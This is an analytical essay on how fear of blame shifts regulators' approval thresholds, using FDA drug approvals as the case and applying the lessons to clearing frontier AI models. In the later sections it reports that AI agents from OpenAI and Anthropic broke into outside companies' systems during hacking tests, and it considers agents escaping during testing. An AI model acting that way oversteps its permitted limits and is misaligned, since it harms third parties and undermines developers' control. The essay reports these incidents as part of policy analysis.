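| Product | What the FDA did at first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
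| Replimune's therapy for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer | Rejected it twice | Approved it on August 6, 2026 |
| uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease | Resisted approval on the existing data | Changed course in June 2026, with a decision due by May 1, 2027 |
| Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine | Refused in February 2026 to consider it | Reversed the refusal after Moderna threatened a formal challenge |

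The Replimune dispute drew the angriest commentary. The Washington Examiner column *What the FDA's latest scandal says about Marty Makary's leadership* noted that melanoma would kill thousands of people by the end of the year, and that tumours had disappeared completely in one in six trial patients. The Wall Street Journal criticised Makary and Prasad by name. Biotech executives and investors complained to the White House while Makary defended the rejections on television, according to The New York Times' *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (2026).

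Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year* that Prasad lost his job twice in less than a year, the second time in April 2026, because he had angered specialty drugmakers and groups for patients with rare diseases. Makary resigned in May, only partly over refused drugs. Vaping executives had told Trump that Makary was blocking their products, while anti-abortion groups accused him of dragging out a review of the abortion pill mifepristone. The Mifepristone complaint was about leaving an approved drug on the market, so Makary was under attack for both kinds of error at once.

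Several companies also complained that FDA staff had earlier given their drugs the go-ahead, but the agency then rejected them or asked for more trials. This made the refusals easier to blame on particular people, because the companies could point to what had changed. Cover (2026) attacked the agency mainly for such reversals in *The FDA keeps breaking its word to dying patients*. Perrone notes that drug executives value predictable decisions even more than fast ones.

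These dismissals and reversals contradict the claim that nobody punishes officials for refusing a drug, but they do not show that the refusals were mistaken. Replimune tested its therapy without a comparison group, and about a quarter of patients responded. Carey reports in *Replimune’s rollercoaster* that FDA briefing documents suggested the company's statistical method had inflated the response rate. The agency's outside advisers disagreed with its scientists and supported the results by ten votes to three. The FDA (2026) said in its approval announcement that it had considered input from clinical experts and patient advocates as well as the trial data. Gardner (2026) reports in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* that a larger trial should produce results in late 2027, and the company can lose the approval if that trial fails.

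The evidence for the Huntington's therapy became less convincing after officials changed their minds. Bell's *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (2026) connects the June decision to the departures of Makary and Prasad. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reports that about three months later, the therapy missed its main goal at 48 months. The company's application relies on three-year results, in which treated patients seemed to decline more slowly than similar people in a separate observational study. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* warns that differences between the two groups could have influenced that result.

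Makary and Prasad are also poor examples of officials who reject drugs to avoid blame. They stood by their decisions through months of public criticism, and Makary defended the decisions on television. They more likely rejected the drugs because they thought the evidence was inadequate.

Their successors have been more accommodating. In October the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of treatments for rare diseases. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) describes the plan as part of a wider "reset" at the agency. The new officials may have learned from what happened to Prasad, or the administration may have chosen people who already favoured flexibility. The new officials also have little job security. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that at the start of December the agency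 got its second temporary head since May, after the White House withdrew its nominee for the permanent job.

### How strict the FDA's standard is

Even if officials fear wrongful approval more than wrongful refusal, they may not refuse too often. Whether they do depends on how much harm each error does, which varies by disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, tried to work out the right balance between the two errors for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States.

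In a standard drug trial, one group of patients takes the new drug and another takes a placebo or the existing treatment. Researchers compare the average results. A useless drug can do well by luck, so they conventionally set a passing mark that it has only a 2.5 per cent chance of reaching. They usually recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80 per cent chance of passing. Unless they recruit more, they can reduce the chance of passing a useless drug only by raising the chance of failing an effective one, and vice versa.

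Montazerhodjat and Lo replaced the convention with a calculation. They measured the harm from each possible error in lost health, using national data on how much harm each disease does. They included harm to future patients who would take a useless drug or miss an effective one, and to people who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial. They then assigned a probability that the drug works and searched for the combination of trial size and passing mark with the lowest expected harm.

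| Disease | Chance of passing a useless drug that minimises expected harm | Compared with the usual 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | Much looser |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | Looser |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% | Looser |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | Stricter |

The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

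If companies tested 1,000 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, about 25 would pass under the usual limit and about 279 under the looser one. But the looser limit would also let more good drugs through. An effective drug with an 80 per cent chance of passing a trial at the usual limit would have about a 99 per cent chance at the looser limit of 27.9 per cent. Only about 1 per cent of patients with the most advanced form of the disease live for five years, so they would lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that doesn't.

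These figures measure how strict the standard is, not why anyone chose it. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the 2.5 per cent convention to manufacturing, where engineers used it to test product quality. An official who had never worried about blame could follow it out of habit. Fear of wrongful approval also does not explain the prostate cancer result well, because a frightened official would not accept twice the error rate that the calculation recommends. But fear of blame may help explain why the convention survives, since a fixed limit spares officials from defending a personal judgement.

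The results also depend on Montazerhodjat and Lo's assumption that every ineffective drug has side effects, which they describe as a worst case. A different estimate of those side effects would change all the limits. The statistical limit does not determine what the FDA approves; for example, the agency approved Replimune's therapy based on a trial with no comparison group.

Officials seem to take the severity of a disease into account, whatever the formal limit. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes an FDA lawyer's remark that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. The agency later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy and, in 2006, for multiple myeloma, another cancer of the blood. This is hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that regulators often avoid wrongful approval "at any cost".

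An official's view of the harm of waiting can also change. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office from 1999, had a reputation for obstruction until his wife developed ovarian cancer in 2012. According to press reports that Cohrssen and Miller cite, approval times for cancer drugs then fell, and Pazdur began calling himself a "regulatory advocate". Many other things could have shortened the reviews, but any effect of Pazdur's change in attitude would have had little to do with public blame.

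### Reputation and the cost of delay

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who later examined the idea of an FDA for AI with Carson Ezell, argues instead that the agency is cautious because it is protecting its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, patients and Congress. That reputation gives the FDA power. Doctors prescribe new drugs partly because they trust its judgement, and companies comply with its demands partly because a fight with it would alarm investors.

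A wrongful approval damages this reputation and is difficult to undo. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but only by publicly admitting a mistake. If it waits instead, it can still approve the drug next year with better evidence. Even an agency with no fear of scandal would therefore have some reason to wait. In Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, the FDA may delay a good drug but always approves it eventually.

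Delay can also hurt the FDA by giving it a reputation for indifference to dying patients, and the harm grows when patients organise and newspapers take up their cause. Carpenter therefore expects the agency to be least cautious about the drugs whose delay would cause it the most trouble. Officials can be blamed for approving a drug, but they can also get credit for refusing one, and refusals have sometimes helped the agency's reputation. In 1962, President Kennedy gave the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market.

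Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with longer hospital stays. That fits the reputation account, because severely ill patients and their families have more reason to protest. It fits a simpler explanation equally well, since an agency that cared only about public health would also hurry with drugs for severe diseases. A better test would compare equally severe diseases whose patient groups differ greatly in strength.

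AIDS fits Carpenter's account, in which activists succeeded by making delay more damaging to the agency. The simple argument about visible victims can treat it only as an exception. Aduhelm is harder for both accounts to explain. Millions of Alzheimer's patients were waiting for a treatment, which made refusal risky for the agency, but the approval damaged the reputation that the agency was supposed to be protecting.

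### Which companies' drugs attract each error

Carpenter and Ting showed in 2007 that some of a regulator's errors could come from the way companies decide what to submit, although critics of the FDA often assume that its mistakes reveal something about its officials. Their model has one company and one regulator. Neither knows exactly how good the product is, but the company has better information at the start. The company can run up to two tests, whose results both see, and before each test it can instead submit the product or give up. The regulator approves the product if its expected quality is above a fixed standard. A promising product meets that standard after one successful test, while a weaker one needs two.

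A company with a weaker product is tempted to submit it after one lucky result, especially if the company is small and finds another test expensive. The regulator knows this, so it treats a small company's early submission with suspicion and rejects some good products along with the bad ones. A large company can test cheaply, so its early submission looks more like a sign of confidence. The regulator trusts that submission more and sometimes approves a bad product as a result.

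After long testing, the regulator becomes more willing to approve a small company's product, because the company must have believed in it to pay for expensive tests. The regulator can infer less from a large company's persistence.

| | Larger company | Smaller company |
|---|---|---|
| **Submits after short testing** | More wrongful approvals | More wrongful refusals |
| **Submits after long testing** | More wrongful refusals | More wrongful approvals |

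Carpenter and Ting tested only the predictions about wrongful approvals, and expected them to hold only among fairly large companies. They measured a company's size by the number of drugs it had previously taken into development. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted an approval as a worse error the more warnings the FDA later had to add to the drug's label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they treated an approval as a probable error if the company later withdrew the drug in another highly developed country, or if the drug never reached five or more of those markets.

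Among drugs with long development times, larger companies had fewer wrongful approvals in both datasets, as the model predicts. The evidence was much weaker for drugs with short development times, where the expected pattern was statistically significant in only one comparison, which included 18 drugs. Carpenter and Ting did not test wrongful refusals, because most drugs approved abroad eventually reach the American market and nobody can identify a good drug that every country rejected.

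Carpenter and Ting also found that wrongful approvals did not increase after a 1992 law introduced company fees and deadlines for reviews, and may have fallen. If so, faster review does not necessarily lead to more dangerous drugs. But methods of detecting hazards improved in the same years, and they acknowledge that this could explain the result.

Carpenter and Ting's model is compatible with blame avoidance. The regulator's standard is higher than the company's, and they suggest that this could reflect the demands of a public or legislature afraid of a safety disaster, but they treat the standard as fixed and do not try to explain it. They show that a pattern of errors is poor evidence about an official's motives. A count of refused products might mostly reflect which companies applied and how long they had tested. Leading AI developers release models every few months and can run many tests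 cheaply, so they most resemble large companies that submit after short testing. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts too many approvals for those companies, but the data on them were also the thinnest.

### When the bias appears, weakens or reverses

Officials have the most reason to refuse a product when it is for healthy people or has good alternatives, because few of those who would have benefited know what they are missing, while an injury stands out. The incentive is stronger if the injury is distinctive enough to trace to the product, and if the legislature that oversees the agency is looking for lax approvals, as it was in Schmidt's day. This incentive probably affects how long a review takes more than its outcome, since most good drugs are eventually approved and even Miller's supervisor wanted only more time.

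The bias toward caution weakens when a disease is deadly, no other treatment exists and the patients know the name of the drug they want. It weakens further when those patients are organised. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen may press the agency to be more cautious, so the strength of the bias depends partly on which groups pay attention to a particular drug. Long testing can also weaken the bias by giving officials more evidence to cite if an approval goes wrong.

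The bias seems to reverse only when those who lose from a refusal can reach someone with the power to remove the official responsible. AIDS activists could embarrass the FDA and change its rules, while the companies and patient groups that opposed Prasad could appeal to a White House that wanted less red tape, and Prasad lost his job twice. Even then, officials could still be blamed for approving a drug, as the complaints about mifepristone showed.

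Frontier AI resembles both cases. A developer whose model is waiting for clearance knows what the delay is costing and can call the White House, as the biotech executives did. The hospitals whose software the model might have repaired are more like the family in Saginaw, because they may not know that the delay affected them.

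## How blame shifts the point at which an official approves

An official's approval threshold is the highest probability of serious harm at which they would still approve a model. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how fear of blame can raise or lower that threshold.

### The public's threshold and the official's

Let *p* be the probability that a model would cause serious harm if officials cleared it. *H* is the cost of that harm to the public, and *D* is the public's loss if officials refuse a model that would have been safe. Clearing the model has an expected cost of *pH*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The public is better off with approval when

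*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If *H* is 9 and *D* is 1, the threshold is 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the public loses 0.45 on average from approval and 0.95 from refusal, so officials should approve. At 20 per cent, the figures are 1.8 and 0.8, so they should refuse.

The same formula applies when a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, in which the threshold depends on the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. Holding back a model is like treatment, because it helps if the danger is real and does harm if it isn't. Doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the formula's. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest this is partly because people don't value benefits and harms equally, and they add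 a weight to the formula to account for it. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation for drug trials also compares the harms of the two possible errors.

An official who cares only about blame replaces *H* and *D* in the formula with *A*, the blame they expect if they clear a model that does harm, and *R*, the blame they expect if they refuse a safe one. Each is the chance that people notice the error and trace it to the decision, multiplied by the penalty if they do. The official's threshold is therefore *R* / (*R* + *A*).

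Suppose the penalty for either error is 10. If people trace a harmful approval to the official 80 per cent of the time and a wrongful refusal only 2 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 8 for a harmful approval (*A*) and 0.2 for a wrongful refusal (*R*). If a developer complains loudly enough that people trace a wrongful refusal to the official 40 per cent of the time, *R* rises to 4.

| | Cost or blame if a cleared model does harm | Cost or blame if a refused model was safe | Ratio | Threshold |
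|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| Official seldom blamed for refusing | 8 | 0.2 | 40 to 1 | 2.4% |
| Official often blamed for refusing | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 | 33% |

Two officials who face the same blame for harm make opposite mistakes if one is seldom blamed for refusing and the other often is. The first is too cautious and turns down a model with a 5 per cent risk, while the second is too permissive and clears one with a 20 per cent risk.

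Blame distorts the decision only when the ratio between the two kinds of blame differs from the ratio of public costs. With *A* at 8, an *R* of about 0.89 would give the official the same threshold as the public, even if the official thought only of their own career. Fear of blame can therefore make an official either too cautious or too lenient. Doubling both kinds of blame would make the official more anxious but would not move the threshold. The distortion affects only models whose risk lies between the official's threshold and the public's. All three decision-makers in the table would approve a model with a 1 per cent risk and refuse one with a 50 per cent risk.

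*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts the FDA in the cautious official's position. Economists have also calculated the ratio that would justify a strict standard. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) cites a result by Tetenov about a decision-maker who wants to minimise the worst possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best choice. A conventional 5 per cent statistical test suits that person only if they give 102 times as much weight to regret over adopting a bad treatment as to regret over rejecting a good one. For a 1 per cent test the figure is 970. These weights seem too lopsided for most products, but they measure how strict the convention is, and habit could sustain it as easily as blame.

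### Credit for success

Officials sometimes get credit for being right. Let *C* be the credit for clearing a safe model and *K* the credit for refusing a dangerous one. The threshold becomes

(*R* + *C*) / (*R* + *C* + *A* + *K*).

Credit for a successful release has the same effect on the threshold as blame for a wrongful refusal. The cautious official's threshold in the table would rise from 2.4 per cent to the public's 10 per cent if a successful release earned them credit of about 0.69. If they instead received credit of 2 for a correct refusal and none for a successful release, their threshold would fall to about 2 per cent.

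A correct refusal is hard to recognise because the harm it prevents never happens. Frances Kelsey got credit for refusing thalidomide because the harm was plain in countries that had allowed it. If no country releases a dangerous model, the official who stopped it can't point to a similar comparison.

Research on natural disasters suggests that voters undervalue prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with government spending and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness, although a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* disputes this and suggests that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Even if it is right, officials act on the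 credit they expect, so they would be just as discouraged if they mistakenly believed that voters don't reward prevention.

### Delay

Officials can usually ask for more time instead of deciding at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the equivalent medical choice. A doctor withholds treatment if disease is very unlikely, treats without further tests if it is very likely, and orders a test in between. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) gives the two errors unequal weights and lets researchers gather follow-up evidence at a fixed cost.

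Suppose a delay causes the public a loss of 0.18 and the extra tests reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. Approving immediately is better than waiting when 9*p* is less than 0.18, and refusing immediately is better than waiting when 1 − *p* is less than 0.18. Replacing these losses with the blame the official would face gives the conditions under which the official would prefer each choice.

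| | Blame or cost of delay | Approves at once | Waits | Refuses at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 0.18 | Below 2% | 2% to 82% | Above 82% |
| Official seldom blamed for refusing or delaying | 0.02 | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Official often blamed for refusing or delaying | 0.4 | Below 5% | 5% to 90% | Above 90% |

The official who is seldom blamed for delay waits at a risk of 1 per cent, even though the public would prefer an immediate release. The official under pressure clears a model with a 4 per cent risk without the tests the public would want.

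Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market, and made some of them feel accountable for their answers. When the drug was not yet on sale and carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it would take. Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion and blame avoidance reinforcing each other. They also caution that choices that look irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another.

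How long it is worth waiting depends on how much the official still has to learn. In the model in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004), an agency watches trial results and keeps revising its estimate of a product's danger. It approves the product once the estimate falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict at first, because new evidence could still change the estimate a great deal, and loosens as the agency learns more. The agency in the model is risk-neutral, so its caution does not come from risk aversion.

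Political demand lowers the barrier to approval. In Carpenter's model, demand depends on the number of patients, the number of citizens who lobby on behalf of each patient, and whether other drugs already treat the disease. The agency in this model cannot reject a product, but some products still never win approval, and a count of formal refusals would miss them.

Legislators can also punish delay directly. The 1992 law that set the FDA's review deadlines linked them to the company fees that paid for many of the agency's staff. Urgent drugs had a six-month deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

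Drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues note that an agency that misses a deadline loses money quickly and predictably, while a bad approval damages its reputation slowly and uncertainly, if at all.

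Some of the difference could arise because difficult drugs take longer to review, but the result held when Carpenter and colleagues compared these drugs with ones approved after similar periods before the law. They add that the benefits of quicker decisions and reduced uncertainty could still outweigh the harm from deadlines.

### Staged release

Staged release lets an official give the public part of a model's benefit while limiting the harm it could do. Suppose a release to selected partners delivers 40 per cent of the benefit and causes a tenth of the harm if the model is dangerous. With *H* at 9 and *D* at 1, full release serves the public best when the risk is below 6.9 per cent, staged release when it is between 6.9 and about 31 per cent, and refusal when it is higher. Without the staged option, officials would have to refuse every model with a risk above 10 per cent.

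The reduction in harm depends on who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a defender and an attacker who both use AI to find software flaws. After finding a flaw, the defender must write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides get the same model at once, the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, but giving it to the defender first creates a head start. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

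Landolt and colleagues find that an early release to defenders is the best choice across the range of capabilities they considered, after weighing the extra security against the drawbacks of waiting. They obtained those capabilities from a panel of language models and assume that the early release reaches only defenders. A leak, or a partner with bad intentions, would reduce the defenders' head start.

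Gradual release also produces evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its dangers, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by using the technology more widely. Waiting delays the benefits, while wider use risks irreversibly spreading a dangerous technology. They recommend a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. This cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer has learned privately.

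Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator wants what the public wants. An official worried about blame may see staged release differently, because blame need not shrink in proportion to harm. Suppose an attack by someone with early access brings half as much blame as an attack after full release, and limited access removes only 40 per cent of the blame for refusing. Then, whatever the risk, either full release or refusal carries less expected blame than staged release. Staged release becomes attractive again if the public would treat an early, limited release as evidence of care and blame the official much less for an attack.

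### Leaving office before the harm appears

A developer can complain about a refusal the same day, but harm from an approval may take years to appear. An official who expects to have left by then can discount the blame for it. If the cautious official, with *A* at 8 and *R* at 0.2, sees only a one in four chance that blame for harm will still reach them, *A* falls to 2 and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, close to the public's 10 per cent. Short tenure therefore corrects this official's excessive caution, but it moves the permissive official's threshold much further from the public's, from 33 to 67 per cent.

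The effect is smaller when harm appears quickly, as it could if criminals used a new model for hacking within weeks. Former officials can also lose their reputations and later jobs over decisions they made in office.

Short terms may favour companies for another reason. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do a good job but also to impress future employers. The regulated company knows its own costs, and it threatens to publicise the regulator's mistakes after a tough decision but keeps quiet after a generous one. Less able regulators are generous too often because generosity hides their mistakes.

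Leaver tested this idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. It predicts that commissioners with longer terms will worry less about their next job and be more willing to review a company's prices when its costs are falling. If companies bribe regulators, longer terms would instead make reviews less likely, because a bribe buys more from someone who will stay longer. The data fitted the reputation explanation. When costs were very low, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points. The extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. But officials who approve frontier models have more to fear from being lenient, because a hospital under cyberattack is a much more conspicuous victim than an overcharged household.

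### Harm beyond any personal penalty

A government can dismiss and disgrace an official, but it cannot increase the penalty a thousandfold when the harm is a thousand times worse. Suppose *H* rises from 9 to 9,000 while *D* stays at 1. The public's threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent, or one chance in 9,000. The cautious official has already counted the worst possible penalty, so *A* stays at 8 and the official's threshold stays at 2.4 per cent. That threshold, which was four times too strict for ordinary harms, is more than 200 times too lenient for a catastrophe.

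Once the penalty has reached its limit, harsher punishment cannot close the gap between the official's threshold and the public's. Blame for refusing would have to fall almost to zero (about 0.0009) before the two thresholds matched. In the worst disasters, the chance of blame might fall, because the institutions that investigate failures would be in disarray.

### Where the calculation breaks down

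The formula requires a value for *p*, which officials may have no good way to estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify a release, lose value when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. An official without a probability can still choose the option with the smallest worst-case blame. Both officials in the first table would then refuse, because 8 is more than either 0.2 or 4. Not knowing *p* could therefore make the permissive official cautious, although a confident developer might persuade them that the risk was low.

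When officials have test results, they can set a threshold for the evidence instead of estimating *p*. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how this threshold rises as a decision-maker gives more weight to the harm from adopting something inferior. Unequal blame can therefore distort decisions even when nobody quantifies the risk.

Most officials also care about what happens to the public. If the cautious official gives equal weight to public losses and personal blame, the threshold is (1 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.2 + 9 + 8), or 6.6 per cent, which is closer to the public's 10 per cent. The permissive official's threshold falls to 23 per cent. The total amount of blame now matters, as well as its ratio. Doubling both kinds of blame would lower the cautious official's threshold to 5.3 per cent, because blame would count for more relative to public losses.

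Professional duty is harder to fit into the formula. An evaluator who believes the job is to report test results accurately may refuse to change them, however much blame they would face. Another may follow a written rule even when they expect this to be worse for the public and for themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the models submitted to an official don't depend on how strict the official is. Developers can respond to a strict official by testing for longer, or by holding back a model they expect to fail, as drug companies do in Carpenter and Ting's model of drug approval. A change in blame could therefore alter how risky the submitted models are, as well as the threshold officials apply to them.

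## Blame for harm and blame for lost competitiveness

An official's approval threshold depends on how much blame would follow a harmful release and how much would follow a needless delay. The calculations above used assumed values for both.

An official can be blamed for harm that a model does, or for lost competitiveness if holding back a model lets rival firms or countries get ahead. The table compares how an American official would usually come to face each kind of blame.

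| | Blame for harm | Competitiveness blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assigns it** | Victims, the press, members of Congress | Developers, investors, business customers, allied governments |
| **How visible the loss is** | Usually obvious if services stop working, less so if data leaks | The missing model is obvious, but any ground lost to China is hard to measure |
| **How easily people trace it to the decision** | Through several uncertain steps | Directly, if the developer knows who asked for the delay |
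| **How soon it arrives** | Days to years after release | Complaints can start the same day |
| **What penalty follows** | Hearings and possibly dismissal, mainly after a conspicuous disaster | A public correction, dismissal, staff cuts or new deadlines |

An official who refuses to approve a model can face both kinds of blame. If criminals exploit a flaw that the model would have found, critics can blame the official for the attack as well as for the developer's lost sales. An attack is more conspicuous than one more death from a common disease that a refused drug could have prevented, so refusing a model may protect an official from blame less than refusing a drug does.

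### From the attack back to the approval

To blame an official for clearing a model, people have to work back from the damage to the decision. In full, that takes five steps:

1. Someone discovers the damage.
2. Investigators find out that an AI model helped to cause it, and which model it was.
3. They rule out the possibility that the attackers would have managed with an older or rival model.
4. They find that an official had cleared the model.
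5. They show that the official had reason to expect the harm.

If each step has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the one before it has, the whole chain succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time, not the 80 per cent assumed in the earlier calculation. With the same penalty of 10, the expected blame for a harmful approval falls from 8 to about 1.7. The official who is seldom blamed for refusing then has a threshold of about 11 per cent, close to the public's 10 per cent, while the threshold of the official under pressure from developers rises from 33 to about 70 per cent. The 70 per cent figure for each step is arbitrary, but an official may face little expected blame for a harmful approval even when every step is more likely than not to succeed.

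*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, uses a theory of blame by Malle and colleagues. In this theory, when someone causes harm unintentionally, people consider whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A formal approval gate gives an official both the duty and the ability. American officials can plausibly deny having either under the June order, because it disclaims any licensing requirement.

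Experiments on blame for AI harm have mostly left out officials. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for harms such as a disinformation campaign, but government officials were not an option. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, and expected developers to pay more.

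*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that adding a developer to the story made participants judge the human user less harshly but barely changed their judgment of the AI. An official in the story might draw some blame away from the developer in the same way. Participants also judged the developer about as harshly for never running safety evaluations as for ignoring them for profit. If people treat governments similarly, an agency would gain little protection from blame by declining to test a model. That is a large extrapolation, because a developer's duty to check its own product is much clearer than an agency's duty to check it.

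How far the chain reaches depends on the kind of harm.

| Step | Cyberattack with a cleared model | Misuse of open weights | Escape during a developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discover the damage** | Likely if services stop | Likely if services stop | Likely if the developer or victim checks its records |
| **Identify the model** | Possible from the developer's records | Hard | Easy |
| **Rule out other tools** | Hard, especially once rivals catch up | Hard | Easy |
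| **Find an approval** | Yes | Only if an official cleared that model | No |
| **Show the official should have known** | Depends on the test results | Easier, because nobody can recall the weights | Does not arise |

Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers using a closed model, which runs on the developer's own machines. The developer can search its records for their requests but has little reason to publish what it finds. Once a comparable Chinese model is available, the official's best defence is that the criminals would have used that one instead. Ferren, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. Officials may therefore be most exposed to blame for attacks in the first few months after a release.

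If a model causes harm, the official's defense for approving it depends on what the testers wrote. If they reported that the model could break into hospital networks, the official has no good defense for clearing it. This gives officials a reason to want thorough tests with reassuring results, but they may also prefer to have no written results at all.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, or they may find that it came from a Chinese developer and that no American official had any say in its release. But an official who approved an open-weight model would have known that no authority could take it back. That official would probably escape blame for most individual attacks, but not for one large enough to make people ask how the weights became public.

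If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes during its developer's tests, the developer knows exactly which model did the damage, and nobody has to guess what a criminal might have used instead. But no official has approved the model, so the chain stops at the fourth step and officials should avoid blame.

### The August 2026 criticism

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that some of its own models had hacked into three companies. Both developers were testing their models' hacking skills when the break-ins happened, and no official's approval had caused them.

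Both Democrats and Trump's own supporters still blamed the White House, Rozen and Alper reported for Reuters on August 6. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff" and called for at least a rudimentary regulatory framework. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, called Trump "AWOL". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, dismissed the administration's voluntary review as one "that no one has seen". Amy Kremer, a right-wing organiser, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House".

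None of them needed the five steps. They blamed the administration for responding weakly and for not setting up rules beforehand. An official therefore cannot escape blame for harm simply by having no formal power to approve models, because people may say that the government should have taken that power.

The critics also suggested that money was a motive. According to Rozen and Alper, technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and the pro-Trump political committee MAGA Inc. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave the committee $25 million in 2025. People are likely to blame a government more if they think it tolerated a danger for money than if they think it misjudged the danger.

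Wyden and Casar had obvious partisan reasons to attack Trump. Bannon and Kremer are better evidence, because they support the president, and Bannon normally opposes the "administrative state". But these are only a few public figures, and they criticized Trump, his staff or the national security establishment as a whole. No one Rozen and Alper quoted singled out an official responsible for testing models. When no official has approved a model, blame seems to fall on the most senior people, so the difficulty of tracing a harm to one decision still protects lower-ranking officials.

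### Who notices a withheld model

Unlike a drug that a company never submits for approval, a frontier model usually attracts attention early, so an official who holds it back disappoints people who already know about it. The developer announces the model, customers plan to use it, and rivals release comparable models that show what it could probably have done.

A delay also uses up more of an AI model's useful life than of a drug's. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing, notes that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. A three-month wait would take up 20 to 30 per cent of such a model's time on the market. The essay also repeats the familiar claim that nobody blames officials for delay.

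The essay is evidence that this claim does not fit AI well. It attacks Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, for saying that the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", as it would a drug. Hassett had not delayed any releases, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, still publicly softened his remark and promised that Trump would support innovators over bureaucracy. An official can evidently be blamed for lost competitiveness just for suggesting that releases be delayed.

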